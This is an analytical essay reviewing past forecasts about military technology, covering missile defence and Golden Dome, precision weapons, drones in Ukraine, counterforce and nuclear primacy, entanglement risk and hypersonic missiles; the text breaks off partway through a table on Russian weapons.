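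In *Defending America*, a paper for a think tank that favours missile defence, Trachtenberg (2025) stresses that American missile defence policy remained limited long after 2002. The Obama administration declined to build defences against Russia or China in the hope that both would become less threatening, but neither did. This makes it hard to blame the Russian and Chinese build-ups on missile defence alone. However, Russian and Chinese planners had to consider what the United States might build next, and in 2016 Congress deleted the word "limited" from its description of the attack that the defences should stop.

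The design of the new weapons is better evidence of motive than speeches are. An underwater drone that crosses an ocean has little advantage over an ordinary ICBM unless its owner fears that ICBMs might not get through. The same is true, though less strongly, of gliders that manoeuvre on their way to the target. Missile defence therefore probably explains much of Russia's choice of novel weapons and a smaller part of China's build-up. These responses have damaged arms-race stability but may have done little harm to crisis stability, because a country confident that its missiles will get through has less reason to fire them early.

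### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against every kind of missile from any adversary, and the administration later named it Golden Dome. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) recounts that he spoke that May of "forever ending" the missile threat. Trump put the cost at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", in January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026).

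The claim that the engineering is settled has recurred almost unchanged since 1966. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) said that Americans no longer needed to ask whether a comprehensive defence was possible, only whether they would decide to build one in time. Resor had better grounds for the claim, because his interceptors were closer to existing than the orbiting ones on which a comprehensive system now depends.

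The orbiting interceptors also revive the 1987 plan. They would hit missiles during boost, before any decoys are released. But each interceptor circles the Earth and is seldom within reach of a launch, so the defence needs a great many to have one in range at every moment. The American Physical Society calculates that stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile with a short boost phase, would take at least 1,600 interceptors, and stopping a salvo of ten would take about 16,000.

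The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its version has 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten missiles at once, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports. In 1987 planners had assumed that a similar number, 7,000 to 10,000, would destroy most of the Soviet SS-18s and SS-19s, a force of more than 600 missiles. The Soviet missiles boosted for longer and stood in silos across a much wider territory, which partly explains the gap.

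Companies have offered cheaper versions. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, for $25 billion. Wright calculates that the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 30 kilograms without fuel, and that fuel makes up most of an interceptor's mass. The target would also stop boosting at about 200 kilometres, well below the satellites' orbits, so an interceptor would have only about three minutes to reach it. He concludes that satellites this light would not work.

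Golden Dome's aims have already narrowed, as those of its predecessors did. Nike-X became a thin defence against China and then a defence of missile silos, and the Strategic Defense Initiative became a plan for protection against limited strikes. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". Under his schedule, described in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage due by 2028 will mostly connect existing weapons and sensors, and a second due by 2035 will use new technologies such as lasers. Trump's forecast can therefore come true only if "fully operational" means the first stage.

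Guetlein's cost forecast of $185 billion over ten years is hard to compare with the budget office's, because the two describe different systems and the Pentagon has refused to brief the office on its design. The claims about progress are more modest and look sound. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The first large tests of the wider system checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). No test so far has involved hitting a missile from orbit. Launching satellites has become much cheaper since the 1980s, which is the best reason to think the space plan might go further this time.

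The programme may also end for political reasons, as the Strategic Defense Initiative partly did. A former Pentagon official warned in November that it might not outlast Trump's presidency, citing its price, partisan disputes and its association with Trump personally (Waterman 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*). That forecast can be checked after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

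Critics again expect Russia and China to build weapons that can get past the defence. If both take as long as they did after 2002, the weapons they design in response will appear in the early 2040s. They could move faster this time, because China is already expanding its force and no treaty now limits Russia's. Russia has reportedly fitted its new Yars-M missile with a separate small engine for each warhead, so that the warheads scatter sooner and an interceptor has less time to hit them while they are still together.

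## Precision weapons and the revolution in military affairs

The sensors and computers that guide missile interceptors also guide bombs, shells and missiles to targets on the ground. In the 1970s Soviet officers began to argue that these precision weapons would change conventional war as much as the tank and the aircraft had. American analysts took up the idea in the 1990s under the name "revolution in military affairs", and several made forecasts for 2020.

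If a bomb must land within 6 metres of a bunker to destroy it, and half the bombs dropped land within 60 metres of the aim point, an air force needs about 330 bombs for a 90 per cent chance of success. If half land within 6 metres, it needs four. Both figures come from the formula that applies to missiles and silos. But even a very accurate bomb is useless if the pilot doesn't know where the bunker is. Soviet theorists therefore wrote about a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons that would let commanders find a target and hit it before it moved.

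### From Soviet theory to a Pentagon forecast

Soviet theorists had discussed a revolution in military affairs since the mid-1970s, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011), a study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. They were reacting to American projects such as Assault Breaker, a plan to destroy Soviet tank columns far behind the front. Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American forces with those of rivals. He noticed the Soviets' anxiety and later recalled that his office had thought it useful to increase it by investing more in these weapons.

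In 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to judge whether the Soviet theorists were right. *The Military-Technical Revolution*, written in 1992 and published by CSBA ten years later (Krepinevich 2002), concluded that they were. Krepinevich thought the change was in its early stages, could take another one or two decades, and might make forces ten or more times as capable. Besides adopting new technology, armed forces would have to reorganise and find new ways of fighting. For example, Germany beat France in 1940 with tanks, planes and radios that both sides had.

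Krepinevich expected war to become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", in which an enemy would probably destroy any target it could see. He listed tanks, manned aircraft, large warships and large satellites as "sunset systems" that would become less central to war.

The Soviet writers also concluded, in Krepinevich's summary, that a country that waited for an attack would steadily lose its ability to win, so defenders might have to strike first. If nuclear rivals reasoned this way, crisis stability would suffer. The evidence since then on the advantage of striking first is mixed. Russia opened its 2022 invasion with missile strikes across Ukraine and failed to win quickly, while Israel's surprise attack on Iran in June 2025 killed senior commanders in the first hours. Neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these wars do not show how two nuclear rivals would behave.

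Krepinevich also forecast that some weaker countries would respond by digging tunnels, hiding their forces or keeping them moving, and that some would seek nuclear weapons. Iran did build a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. North Korea did get the bomb, but its programme began before American precision weapons became famous in the 1991 Gulf War, so that war can't have been the original motive.

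Michael Vickers of CSBA put a date on the forecast in "Warfare in 2020" (1996). That November he presented his ideas at a Pentagon-sponsored meeting, summarised in Brown and Furrow's *Revolution in Military Affairs Conference* (1997). He thought that unmanned systems could come to dominate air warfare, that ground forces could fight widely scattered instead of along a front, and that many naval operations could move underwater. He expected rivals to use missiles and other weapons to keep American forces out of their regions. Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy at Johns Hopkins University, complained that the participants had never properly addressed Vickers's theme, a world in which both sides have these capabilities, and asked whether wars in such a world would become inconclusive.

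Vickers and Martinage (2001), in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*, reported on nine major wargames that grew out of this work. They set the games in about 2025–2030 and pitted the United States against a rival modelled on a rising China. In every game, they assumed that nuclear weapons would keep the war limited and that both sides could fire more missiles than the interceptors in any one area could stop. They admitted that these assumptions might be wrong but never varied them, so the games couldn't test them.

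The assumption about interceptors has held up well. In the 2026 war with Iran, American and Gulf stocks ran low, even though Iran is much weaker than the imagined rival and relied partly on cheap drones. The assumption about nuclear weapons is untested because the United States and China have not fought.

### The sceptics

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution argued in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, written in the late 1990s, that computers can pass on only what sensors collect. In the Gulf War, weather, dust and smoke had badly degraded infrared and laser systems, and radar on the F-15E had trouble telling tanks from trucks. During their operation in Somalia, US forces located and destroyed only about two of the 60 mortars fired in Mogadishu. O'Hanlon also noted that precision-guided bombs dated from the Vietnam War, so their performance in the Gulf War had taken decades to develop.

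O'Hanlon singled out a 1997 Air Force claim that in the first quarter of the 21st century the United States would be able to find, track and target "anything of consequence" on the face of the Earth in near real time. He thought this might be true of tanks and ships but not of soldiers among civilians or weapons in trucks and caves. That period ended in 2025, and he was right. Israel kept Gaza under intense surveillance, yet for two years it could not find many of the hostages there.

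The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the damage a new weapon does depends on how the other side fights. Troops who disperse, take cover and coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery can survive modern firepower, and Iraq's army did these things badly in 1991. In his view, the coalition's lopsided victory owed as much to Iraqi blunders as to American technology. The war in Ukraine supports his argument. Both armies have precision weapons, but they have dispersed and dug in, and the front has moved slowly for years. Krepinevich had expected precision weapons to let an attacker cripple an enemy in one simultaneous blow, which has not happened in Ukraine.

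### Eighty-one statements about 2020

The most careful test of the 1990s forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020 and found five suitable sources: Vickers's paper, a 2000 book by O'Hanlon, the army's "Army After Next" project (a few of whose forecasts were for 2025), an article in *US News & World Report*, and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. They considered Krepinevich's assessment prescient but left it out because it gave no date for its forecasts. They also left out a 1998 article by Biddle that contained little about specific technologies.

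The five sources yielded 81 statements, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior army scientists, all with doctorates, then judged whether each had come true. They assessed only statements in their own fields, so each statement received between four and ten verdicts, 637 in all. A statement counted as true if someone in any technologically developed country had finished the system and proved it in tests, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally. The assessors could give partial credit. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

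The statements scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. The 38 about information technologies (sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, chance would produce a gap this large about 0.4 per cent of the time, or 3.5 per cent if half-true statements count as wrong. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000 found a similar advantage for those about computers and communications.

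The standard behind the score of 0.76 over 20 years or more was easier to meet than it looks, because some of the systems already existed or nearly did. Peters's novel had drones working as scouts in 2020, but American forces were already using them that way in the Gulf War, the year the novel came out.

Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would be available. The same change from "could" to "will" distorted the missile forecasts of the 1990s. It can make a cautious forecaster look wrong or give full credit to someone who only mentioned a possibility. Without probabilities, no one can calculate a Brier score or check calibration.

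The score also doesn't show whether there was a revolution, because it averages the sceptic's successes with those of the enthusiasts. O'Hanlon, the sceptic, supplied 33 of the statements, more than any other source. In some of them he predicted that certain weapons would not appear, including lasers on aircraft or ground vehicles. Peters and the magazine article predicted that aircraft would carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft.

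More seriously, Kott and Perconti did not count false negatives, which they acknowledge are just as serious as false alarms. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technologies, and all strategic questions. They did not require a system to have proved itself in combat, because that depends on whether a war happens. These choices make sense for a laboratory deciding what research to fund, but they mean the 0.76 measures only whether devices existed, not how well they worked in war, how rivals responded or what happened to deterrence.

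### O'Hanlon grades himself

In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 fields and forecast how much each would change by 2020. He reasoned that most major weapons take about 20 years to develop, so the weapons of 2020 should already have been visible in laboratories. Physics also ruled out some advances that enthusiasts had talked about, such as making the oceans transparent, because light and radar penetrate no more than about 200 metres of water.

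He used three grades. "Moderate" meant that performance would improve by a few tens of per cent at most, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not attempt. He graded two fields as revolutionary (computer hardware and software), eight as high and 19 as moderate.

In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon reviewed the list in 2018 and gave himself an A-minus. He kept 19 of the 29 ratings and revised ten, including all eight of his "high" ratings. He lowered seven of those to moderate, among them chemical sensors, laser communications and nonlethal weapons, and raised robotics to revolutionary. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

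By his own revised grades, O'Hanlon got 66 per cent of his forecasts right. Predicting "moderate" every time would have got 24 of the 29 right, or 83 per cent, but would have missed computers and robotics, which mattered most. One way to account for this is to square the number of grades by which each forecast missed, which gives large errors more weight, as the Brier score does. The table also includes a rule that predicts revolutionary change in computer hardware and software and moderate change everywhere else. Any reader of the 1990s literature could have used this rule, because computing power had been doubling about every two years for decades.

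| Forecast for 2020 | Fields graded correctly, out of 29 | Total error, in grades | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon (2000) | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate change in every field | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| Revolutionary change in computers, moderate in the rest | 26 | 4 | 6 |

O'Hanlon's forecasts were never off by more than one grade, so they score better than the "all moderate" rule when large errors are weighted more heavily. They score worse than the computer rule on every measure. His detailed study of the other 27 fields produced seven false alarms and one useful hint, that robotics would change faster than most.

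O'Hanlon did much better than the enthusiasts he was arguing against. By his account, they tended to claim that many fields, from rockets to ground vehicles, were starting to advance about as fast as computers. A forecaster who had graded all 29 fields as "high" would have been right about two.

The grades are not entirely reliable, because O'Hanlon was judging his own work and did so two years early. He reports that infrared detectors had become up to 100 times more sensitive in 20 years, measured by the number of pixels, but he left optical and infrared sensors at "moderate" because infrared light still can't pass through soil, water or metal. That does limit what the sensors can do on a battlefield, but it isn't how he defined the grade. Regrading that field as "high" would take one correct answer away from each of the three forecasts in the table and leave their order the same.

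### Drones after 2018

In 2018 O'Hanlon regarded robotics as a revolutionary field but wrote that drones had changed only "niche areas of military operations" and had generally not displaced older systems. These judgements were compatible at the time, because armed American drones could do something earlier aircraft could not, which was to watch a person for hours and then fire at them. But they mostly operated over countries that had little means of shooting them down.

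The verdict began to look doubtful before O'Hanlon's forecast period ended. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy large numbers of Armenian tanks, guns and air defences. O'Hanlon's own view was also changing. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change* (2022), published a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he noted that a small drone with a range of about a kilometre cost only hundreds of dollars. He warned that defences against swarms of small drones were underdeveloped and that some attackers would probably get through.

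He expected many countries to be able to attack with swarms in the following 20 years. In Ukraine, drones became a main weapon in about two years, although human pilots steered most of them one at a time. Both sides now build millions of small drones and use them to find targets, direct artillery and attack single vehicles or soldiers. In 2026 Iran combined drones with missiles to wear down American and Gulf defences. Drones are therefore not "niche" today.

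His point about displacement has proved more accurate. Russia still relies heavily on artillery, glide bombs and ballistic missiles, and Ukraine has needed scarce Patriot interceptors chiefly against the ballistic missiles. Drones have mostly supplemented older weapons and made some of them more effective, since artillery is far more useful when a drone shows gunners where their shells land.

After 34 years, Krepinevich's forecast has proved right about two of its four "sunset systems", although its horizon was one or two decades. Tanks have become less central in Ukraine, where crews often keep them well behind the front for fear of drones, and large satellites are losing ground to networks of small ones. But the United States still builds its navy around aircraft carriers, and Israeli and American pilots in manned aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

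Krepinevich had a better record on precision weapons themselves. In *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (2003), he reported that guided weapons made up 7 per cent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991, about 30 per cent in Yugoslavia in 1999, roughly 60 per cent in Afghanistan and 70 per cent in Iraq in 2003. He nevertheless called the revolution unfinished, because American forces had beaten weak opponents who fought in old ways. He was right to be cautious, since the fighting in Ukraine, where both sides could find and hit each other, looked very different from those quick American victories.

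Vickers's forecast for 2020 was too early, but parts of it describe 2026 well. Unmanned systems now dominate the air just above the front in Ukraine, and the infantry fight in small, scattered groups. Anyone scoring these ideas in 2020 would have marked them mostly wrong. Scoring them now gives a better result, but it also gives Vickers several extra years in which to be right. Cohen's question about inconclusive wars also looks much better now than it would have in 2003.

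### Why he missed robotics and cyber attack

O'Hanlon said his forecast had underestimated robotics, partly because he looked at technologies one at a time. He also said he had not foreseen how vulnerable computers would make armed forces to cyber attack, a vulnerability he thought might be the most important development of the period. He attributed this oversight to the armed forces' own carelessness.

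A small drone combines a processor, a camera, a radio link, a motor and satellite navigation. Most of these parts improved steadily, without any single breakthrough. In his revised grades, O'Hanlon rated the change in radio communications, optical sensors and engines as only moderate. The revolution came from combining small, cheap versions of many parts. The wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also gave American forces urgent reasons to experiment with drones, which could hunt for insurgents without risking a pilot.

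O'Hanlon correctly forecast the progress of computers, but he did not foresee the cyber vulnerability that armed forces would create by putting them into nearly every weapon and supply system with little thought for how an enemy might break in. His mistake was about how organisations would behave. His *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* accordingly describes the main difficulty as predicting whether armed forces will take advantage of new technology or leave themselves exposed to it.

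Forecasters described small drones but did not work out what would happen when the drones cost a few hundred dollars and armies could buy them by the million. Kott and Perconti's list includes palm-sized drones that would send pictures to front-line troops, from the 1996 magazine article. It also includes swarms of armed drones that would destroy many ground targets, a forecast they traced to three sources, including O'Hanlon's book. Tracy calls small drones in Ukraine a false negative, but this is true only of their effect on war.

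Grading every combination of the 29 fields is impractical, because they make 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three. But a forecaster could have started with the ten fields that O'Hanlon expected to change fastest and asked what each of their 45 pairs would make possible. One of those pairs was robotics and computer software.

Another approach is to assume a large improvement and explore the consequences. Stephen Rosen of Harvard gave an example at the 1996 conference that Brown and Furrow summarised. After the US Navy built its first aircraft carriers, it wasn't sure how to use them. Its analysts ran wargames that assumed a carrier could launch 200 aircraft at once, far more than any carrier could then manage. According to Rosen, the games were the key to working out how to fight with carriers, and they led to exercises at sea that tested the new ideas.

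O'Hanlon's forecast for 2040 keeps his original method but adds ten fields, including offensive cyber operations, artificial intelligence and battery-powered engines. He expects faster change than in the previous 20 years, driven mainly by computers. He also adds a field for linking systems together, so combinations of systems now receive one of the 39 grades.

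## Conventional threats to nuclear forces

A network of sensors and guided weapons that can destroy a tank might also destroy a nuclear missile launcher. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, forecast that accurate weapons and better sensors would make nuclear arsenals vulnerable to a first strike. Acton warned in 2018 that non-nuclear attacks on radars, satellites and bases that also serve nuclear forces could start a nuclear war by mistake. Many officials expected hypersonic missiles, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, to get past any defence and upset deterrence.

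### A first strike on paper

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. During the Cold War, neither superpower could do this to the other, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD).

The argument began with the decay of Russia's forces. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, a version for general readers, reported that Russia had 58 per cent fewer ICBMs and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in 1990. Its nine submarines made about two patrols a year between them and usually sat in port. Its mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons, and its warning radars had a gap facing the Pacific.

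Lieber and Press then modelled an American surprise attack in four steps:

1. They listed Russia's long-range nuclear forces as targets, from missile silos and mobile-missile garrisons to bomber bases and submarines.
2. They aimed the most accurate American warheads at the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones at the forces that could react soonest.
3. They gave every Russian system at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile, because Russia would struggle to see either coming.
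4. They used published figures for accuracy, explosive power and reliability to calculate what would survive.

In the model, the American attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian target. That result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if they were only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. The paper stressed that a real attack might fail and was not expected.

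In 2017 they returned to the subject in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their new study. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 166 intact at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate. Two missiles could still destroy several cities, so an attacker would want to use three warheads per silo, which gives an 82 per cent chance of destroying all 200.

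Part of the improvement came from a new fuze. According to *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (2017), a warhead that would once have landed too far beyond a silo to destroy it now explodes above it. A decade earlier, only about a fifth of American submarine warheads could threaten such hard targets.

The figure of 82 per cent assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but some failures would save many silos at once. For example, if the victim sees the attack coming and launches its missiles in time, the warheads hit empty silos. Leitenberg's (2026) history of American counterforce lists launch on warning among the constraints on a disarming strike, along with unreliable missiles, aiming bias and "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next to arrive. Other critics thought the arithmetic was irrelevant, because hardly any political stake would justify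 risking even a small retaliation.

### What Russia and China built

In 2006 Lieber and Press expected the nuclear balance to keep shifting in America's favour in the coming years. For general readers they added that Russia and China would live in the shadow of American primacy unless Washington changed its policies or the two countries increased the size and readiness of their forces. They thought the United States could keep a first-strike capability against China for a decade or more.

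The Russian nuclear analyst Safranchuk (2006) reported that even conservatives such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov dismissed the idea of American primacy. The Russian government nevertheless repaired most of the weaknesses on which the model's result depended. It replaced its old mobile missiles with the new Yars and put eight Borei-class missile submarines into service between 2013 and 2025. It also built a chain of new early-warning radars, which officials said covered every approach to the country by 2017. Its forces became more ready even as it cut its deployed warheads under New START.

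In 2006, China had 18 silo-based missiles that could reach the continental United States, and aiming three warheads at each would have taken 54 American warheads. China now has about 350 ICBM silos. Aiming three warheads at each would take 1,050, about two-thirds of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy. An attacker would have to target every silo, even if some were empty, and would still have to find China's mobile missiles and submarines.

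*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a study from a Dutch think tank, lists five ways to secure a second-strike capability. A country can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy, hide them, move them, harden their shelters, or loosen control over who may launch them. China has used all of these except, as far as outsiders know, the last. The Pentagon also believes China is preparing to adopt a launch-on-warning posture.

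Lieber and Press were therefore wrong that the balance would keep shifting towards the United States, although they may have been right about China for the first ten years. The popular version of their forecast was not refuted, because it applied only if Russia and China did not improve their forces, and both did. They did better in 2017, when they wrote that arms racing "seems nearly inevitable", and researchers found China's new silo fields four years later. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years.

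China's build-up is good evidence that a rival will respond to a threat to its missiles, but China had other reasons to build, including its growing wealth and American missile defence. The political part of the 2006 forecast is even harder to judge. According to Blair and Chen (2006), Lieber and Press expected relations between the great powers to worsen and nuclear war to become more likely. Relations have deteriorated badly, but more because of Ukraine and Taiwan than because of missile silos.

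### Hiding on land and at sea

Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to hide, just as more accurate weapons had made hardened sites easier to destroy. For example, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but Lieber and Press thought radar satellites, drones and faster data links would make mobile missiles much easier to find.

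The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 partly supports these forecasts. Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in 12 days. But its aircraft flew over Iran almost unopposed, and no attacker could expect that over Russia or China. Iran also kept firing until the ceasefire, whereas an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to find every launcher within minutes.

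Some forecasters have gone further and predicted "transparent oceans" in which submarines can't hide. In 2020 researchers at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, because many kinds of sensor were improving at once and ways of hiding would not keep up. O'Hanlon had rejected the idea in 2000, but his argument covered only light and radar, while navies mostly detect submarines by sound, which travels much farther in water.

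The number of sensors needed to find a submarine depends heavily on their detection range. Suppose a submarine can hide anywhere in 40 million square kilometres, about half of the Atlantic. Covering the whole area takes about 127,000 sensors if each can detect the submarine within 10 kilometres, but only about 5,000 if each can detect it within 50 kilometres. Because a fivefold gain in range reduces the number by a factor of 25, even a moderate improvement could greatly reduce the number needed. Quieter submarines shorten the detection range and so increase the number.

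A navy also doesn't need to search the whole ocean if it can follow a submarine from port. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy then but later became quieter. Chinese submarines still have to pass through straits that American and Japanese forces watch, so they could become easy to track long before American submarines do.

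Public evidence suggests that missile submarines remain hard to find. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. The United States, Britain, Russia and China are all building new missile submarines, and the American boats should serve into the 2080s. Governments would be unlikely to spend so much on submarines they expected rivals to track. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a navy that could track its rival's submarines would keep that secret, as the US Navy did in the Cold War. The Australian forecast also has more than twenty years to run.

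### Acton on entanglement

Conventional weapons could also threaten nuclear forces without anyone planning a first strike, as Acton argued in a 2018 article, "Escalation through Entanglement". Armed forces increasingly use the same satellites, radars and communications for nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect ICBMs and help missile defences track short-range conventional missiles. An enemy losing a conventional war would have good reason to attack those satellites, but doing so would also weaken America's ability to detect a nuclear strike.

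Acton described three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The victim might mistake it for the opening of a nuclear first strike. The victim might fear that it was about to lose the sensors it needed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and so strike the enemy's nuclear forces while it still could. Or it might fear for the survival of its own nuclear forces and use or threaten to use them early.

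The United States and Russia have also treated attacks on their nuclear forces as possible grounds for nuclear use. In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. In a policy published in June 2020, Russia said it could use nuclear weapons if an attack hit sites whose loss would undermine its nuclear retaliation.

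### Attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and a few days later attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Both were part of a chain of radars that Russia had built since 2006. A Ukrainian official said Russia was using such radars to track Ukraine's drones and missiles. American officials disagreed, and told Ukraine they worried that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

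On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several air bases, one of them in Siberia, with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but US officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which carry nuclear cruise missiles as part of Russia's deterrent and had been firing conventional ones at Ukrainian cities for three years.

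Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, and it isn't publicly known to have raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. After the bomber raid, it launched large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine. Strikes on sites with some nuclear role have since become fairly common. Ukraine spent much of October 2026 attacking military airfields and ballistic-missile factories, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in October* (2026). *Ukraine strikes Russian plant producing Iskander missile parts, military says* (Rannou, 2026) describes an attack on a plant that makes propellant for conventional Iskander missiles and has developed fuel for the Topol-M, a nuclear ICBM.

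Acton was right that a country fighting a conventional war would attack systems that also serve its enemy's nuclear forces. Ukraine's bomber raid is a clear example, because Ukraine wanted to stop the cruise missiles and had no other way to reach the aircraft. Escalation did not follow, but there are good reasons not to count this heavily against him.

A few attacks without a nuclear response are weak evidence about the size of a small risk. Four of the most serious incidents are a drone attack on two bomber bases in December 2022, the two radar attacks and the June 2025 raid. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear response, the chance of no nuclear response to any of them would still have been 66 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 96 per cent. The record therefore lowers the odds of the higher risk, relative to the lower one, by less than a third. It is strong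 evidence against the view that such attacks would probably bring a nuclear response, because at 50 per cent each the chance of avoiding one all four times would have been only 6 per cent.

The war in Ukraine also does not meet the main condition in Acton's argument. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders could not mistake its drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. They could have mistaken an American attack on the same radars for the start of an American one. Russia may also have held back because it was winning ground, or because it would have lost China's support by using nuclear weapons.

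The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to testing Acton's argument. On 10 May India struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that runs Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, then denied that one had been scheduled, and a ceasefire began that day. Sceptics can argue that neither side came near nuclear use, while Acton's supporters can argue that a conventional strike so close to a nuclear headquarters alarmed Washington enough to make it press for a ceasefire.

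In November 2024, Russia changed its published policy to say that it would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. The United States was then letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia, which is a more likely reason for the change than the radar strikes.

### Claims about hypersonic missiles

The case for a hypersonic revolution rested on confusing terminology. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, or Mach 5, but ordinary ballistic missiles with ranges of more than a few hundred kilometres also fly that fast. Hypersonic weapons differ because they use lift from the air to stay up for much of their flight, which lets them manoeuvre. A boost-glide missile is launched by a rocket and then glides without power, while a hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that keeps propelling it through the air.

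Enthusiasts claimed that hypersonic weapons would reach their targets faster than any alternative, that existing sensors couldn't detect them, and that nobody could intercept them. Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there was "no defense against hypersonic". Some analysts added that leaders would have too little time to identify an attack, let alone decide how to respond.

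Tracy and the physicist David Wright had doubted all three claims before there was any combat evidence. They modelled a glider's flight and found that it would take longer to cross intercontinental distances than a ballistic missile fired on a flattened path. Air friction would also heat the glider so much that existing satellites could detect it for most of the flight. In *Beyond the Hype*, an interview in Texas National Security Review, Tracy says they had also predicted that gliders would be unusually vulnerable to terminal defences, which attack a missile in its last minutes. Drag slows a glider all the way to its target.

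As a rough calculation, suppose a glider's lift is 2.6 times its drag, about the figure estimated for an American test vehicle. To stay up, it must produce lift nearly equal to its weight, so drag slows it by 3 to 4 metres per second every second. If it begins its glide at 3 kilometres per second, it will have slowed to about half that speed after 1,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile fired the same distance also needs a speed of about 3 kilometres per second, but it spends most of its flight above the atmosphere and re-enters with nearly all of that speed.

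### Four Russian weapons in combat

Tracy tested such forecasts in a study of Russian weapons in Ukraine. He studied four weapons that Russia used for the first time in this war, all from the category of weapons that deliver large explosives accurately from about 100 to a few thousand kilometres away. Choosing by category made him less likely to pick only weapons that had disappointed people. For each weapon, he compared what officials, scholars and journalists expected with how it performed, then traced how they spoke about it afterwards.

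| Weapon | Design | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal | Version of the Iskander-M missile that aircraft launch; range about 500 km | A "game-changing" missile that nobody could intercept | Ukraine reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to stop it |
| Tsirkon | Hypersonic cruise missile; Russia claims Mach 9 and over 1,000 km | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | Ukraine reportedly stopped just over a third by the end of 2024 |
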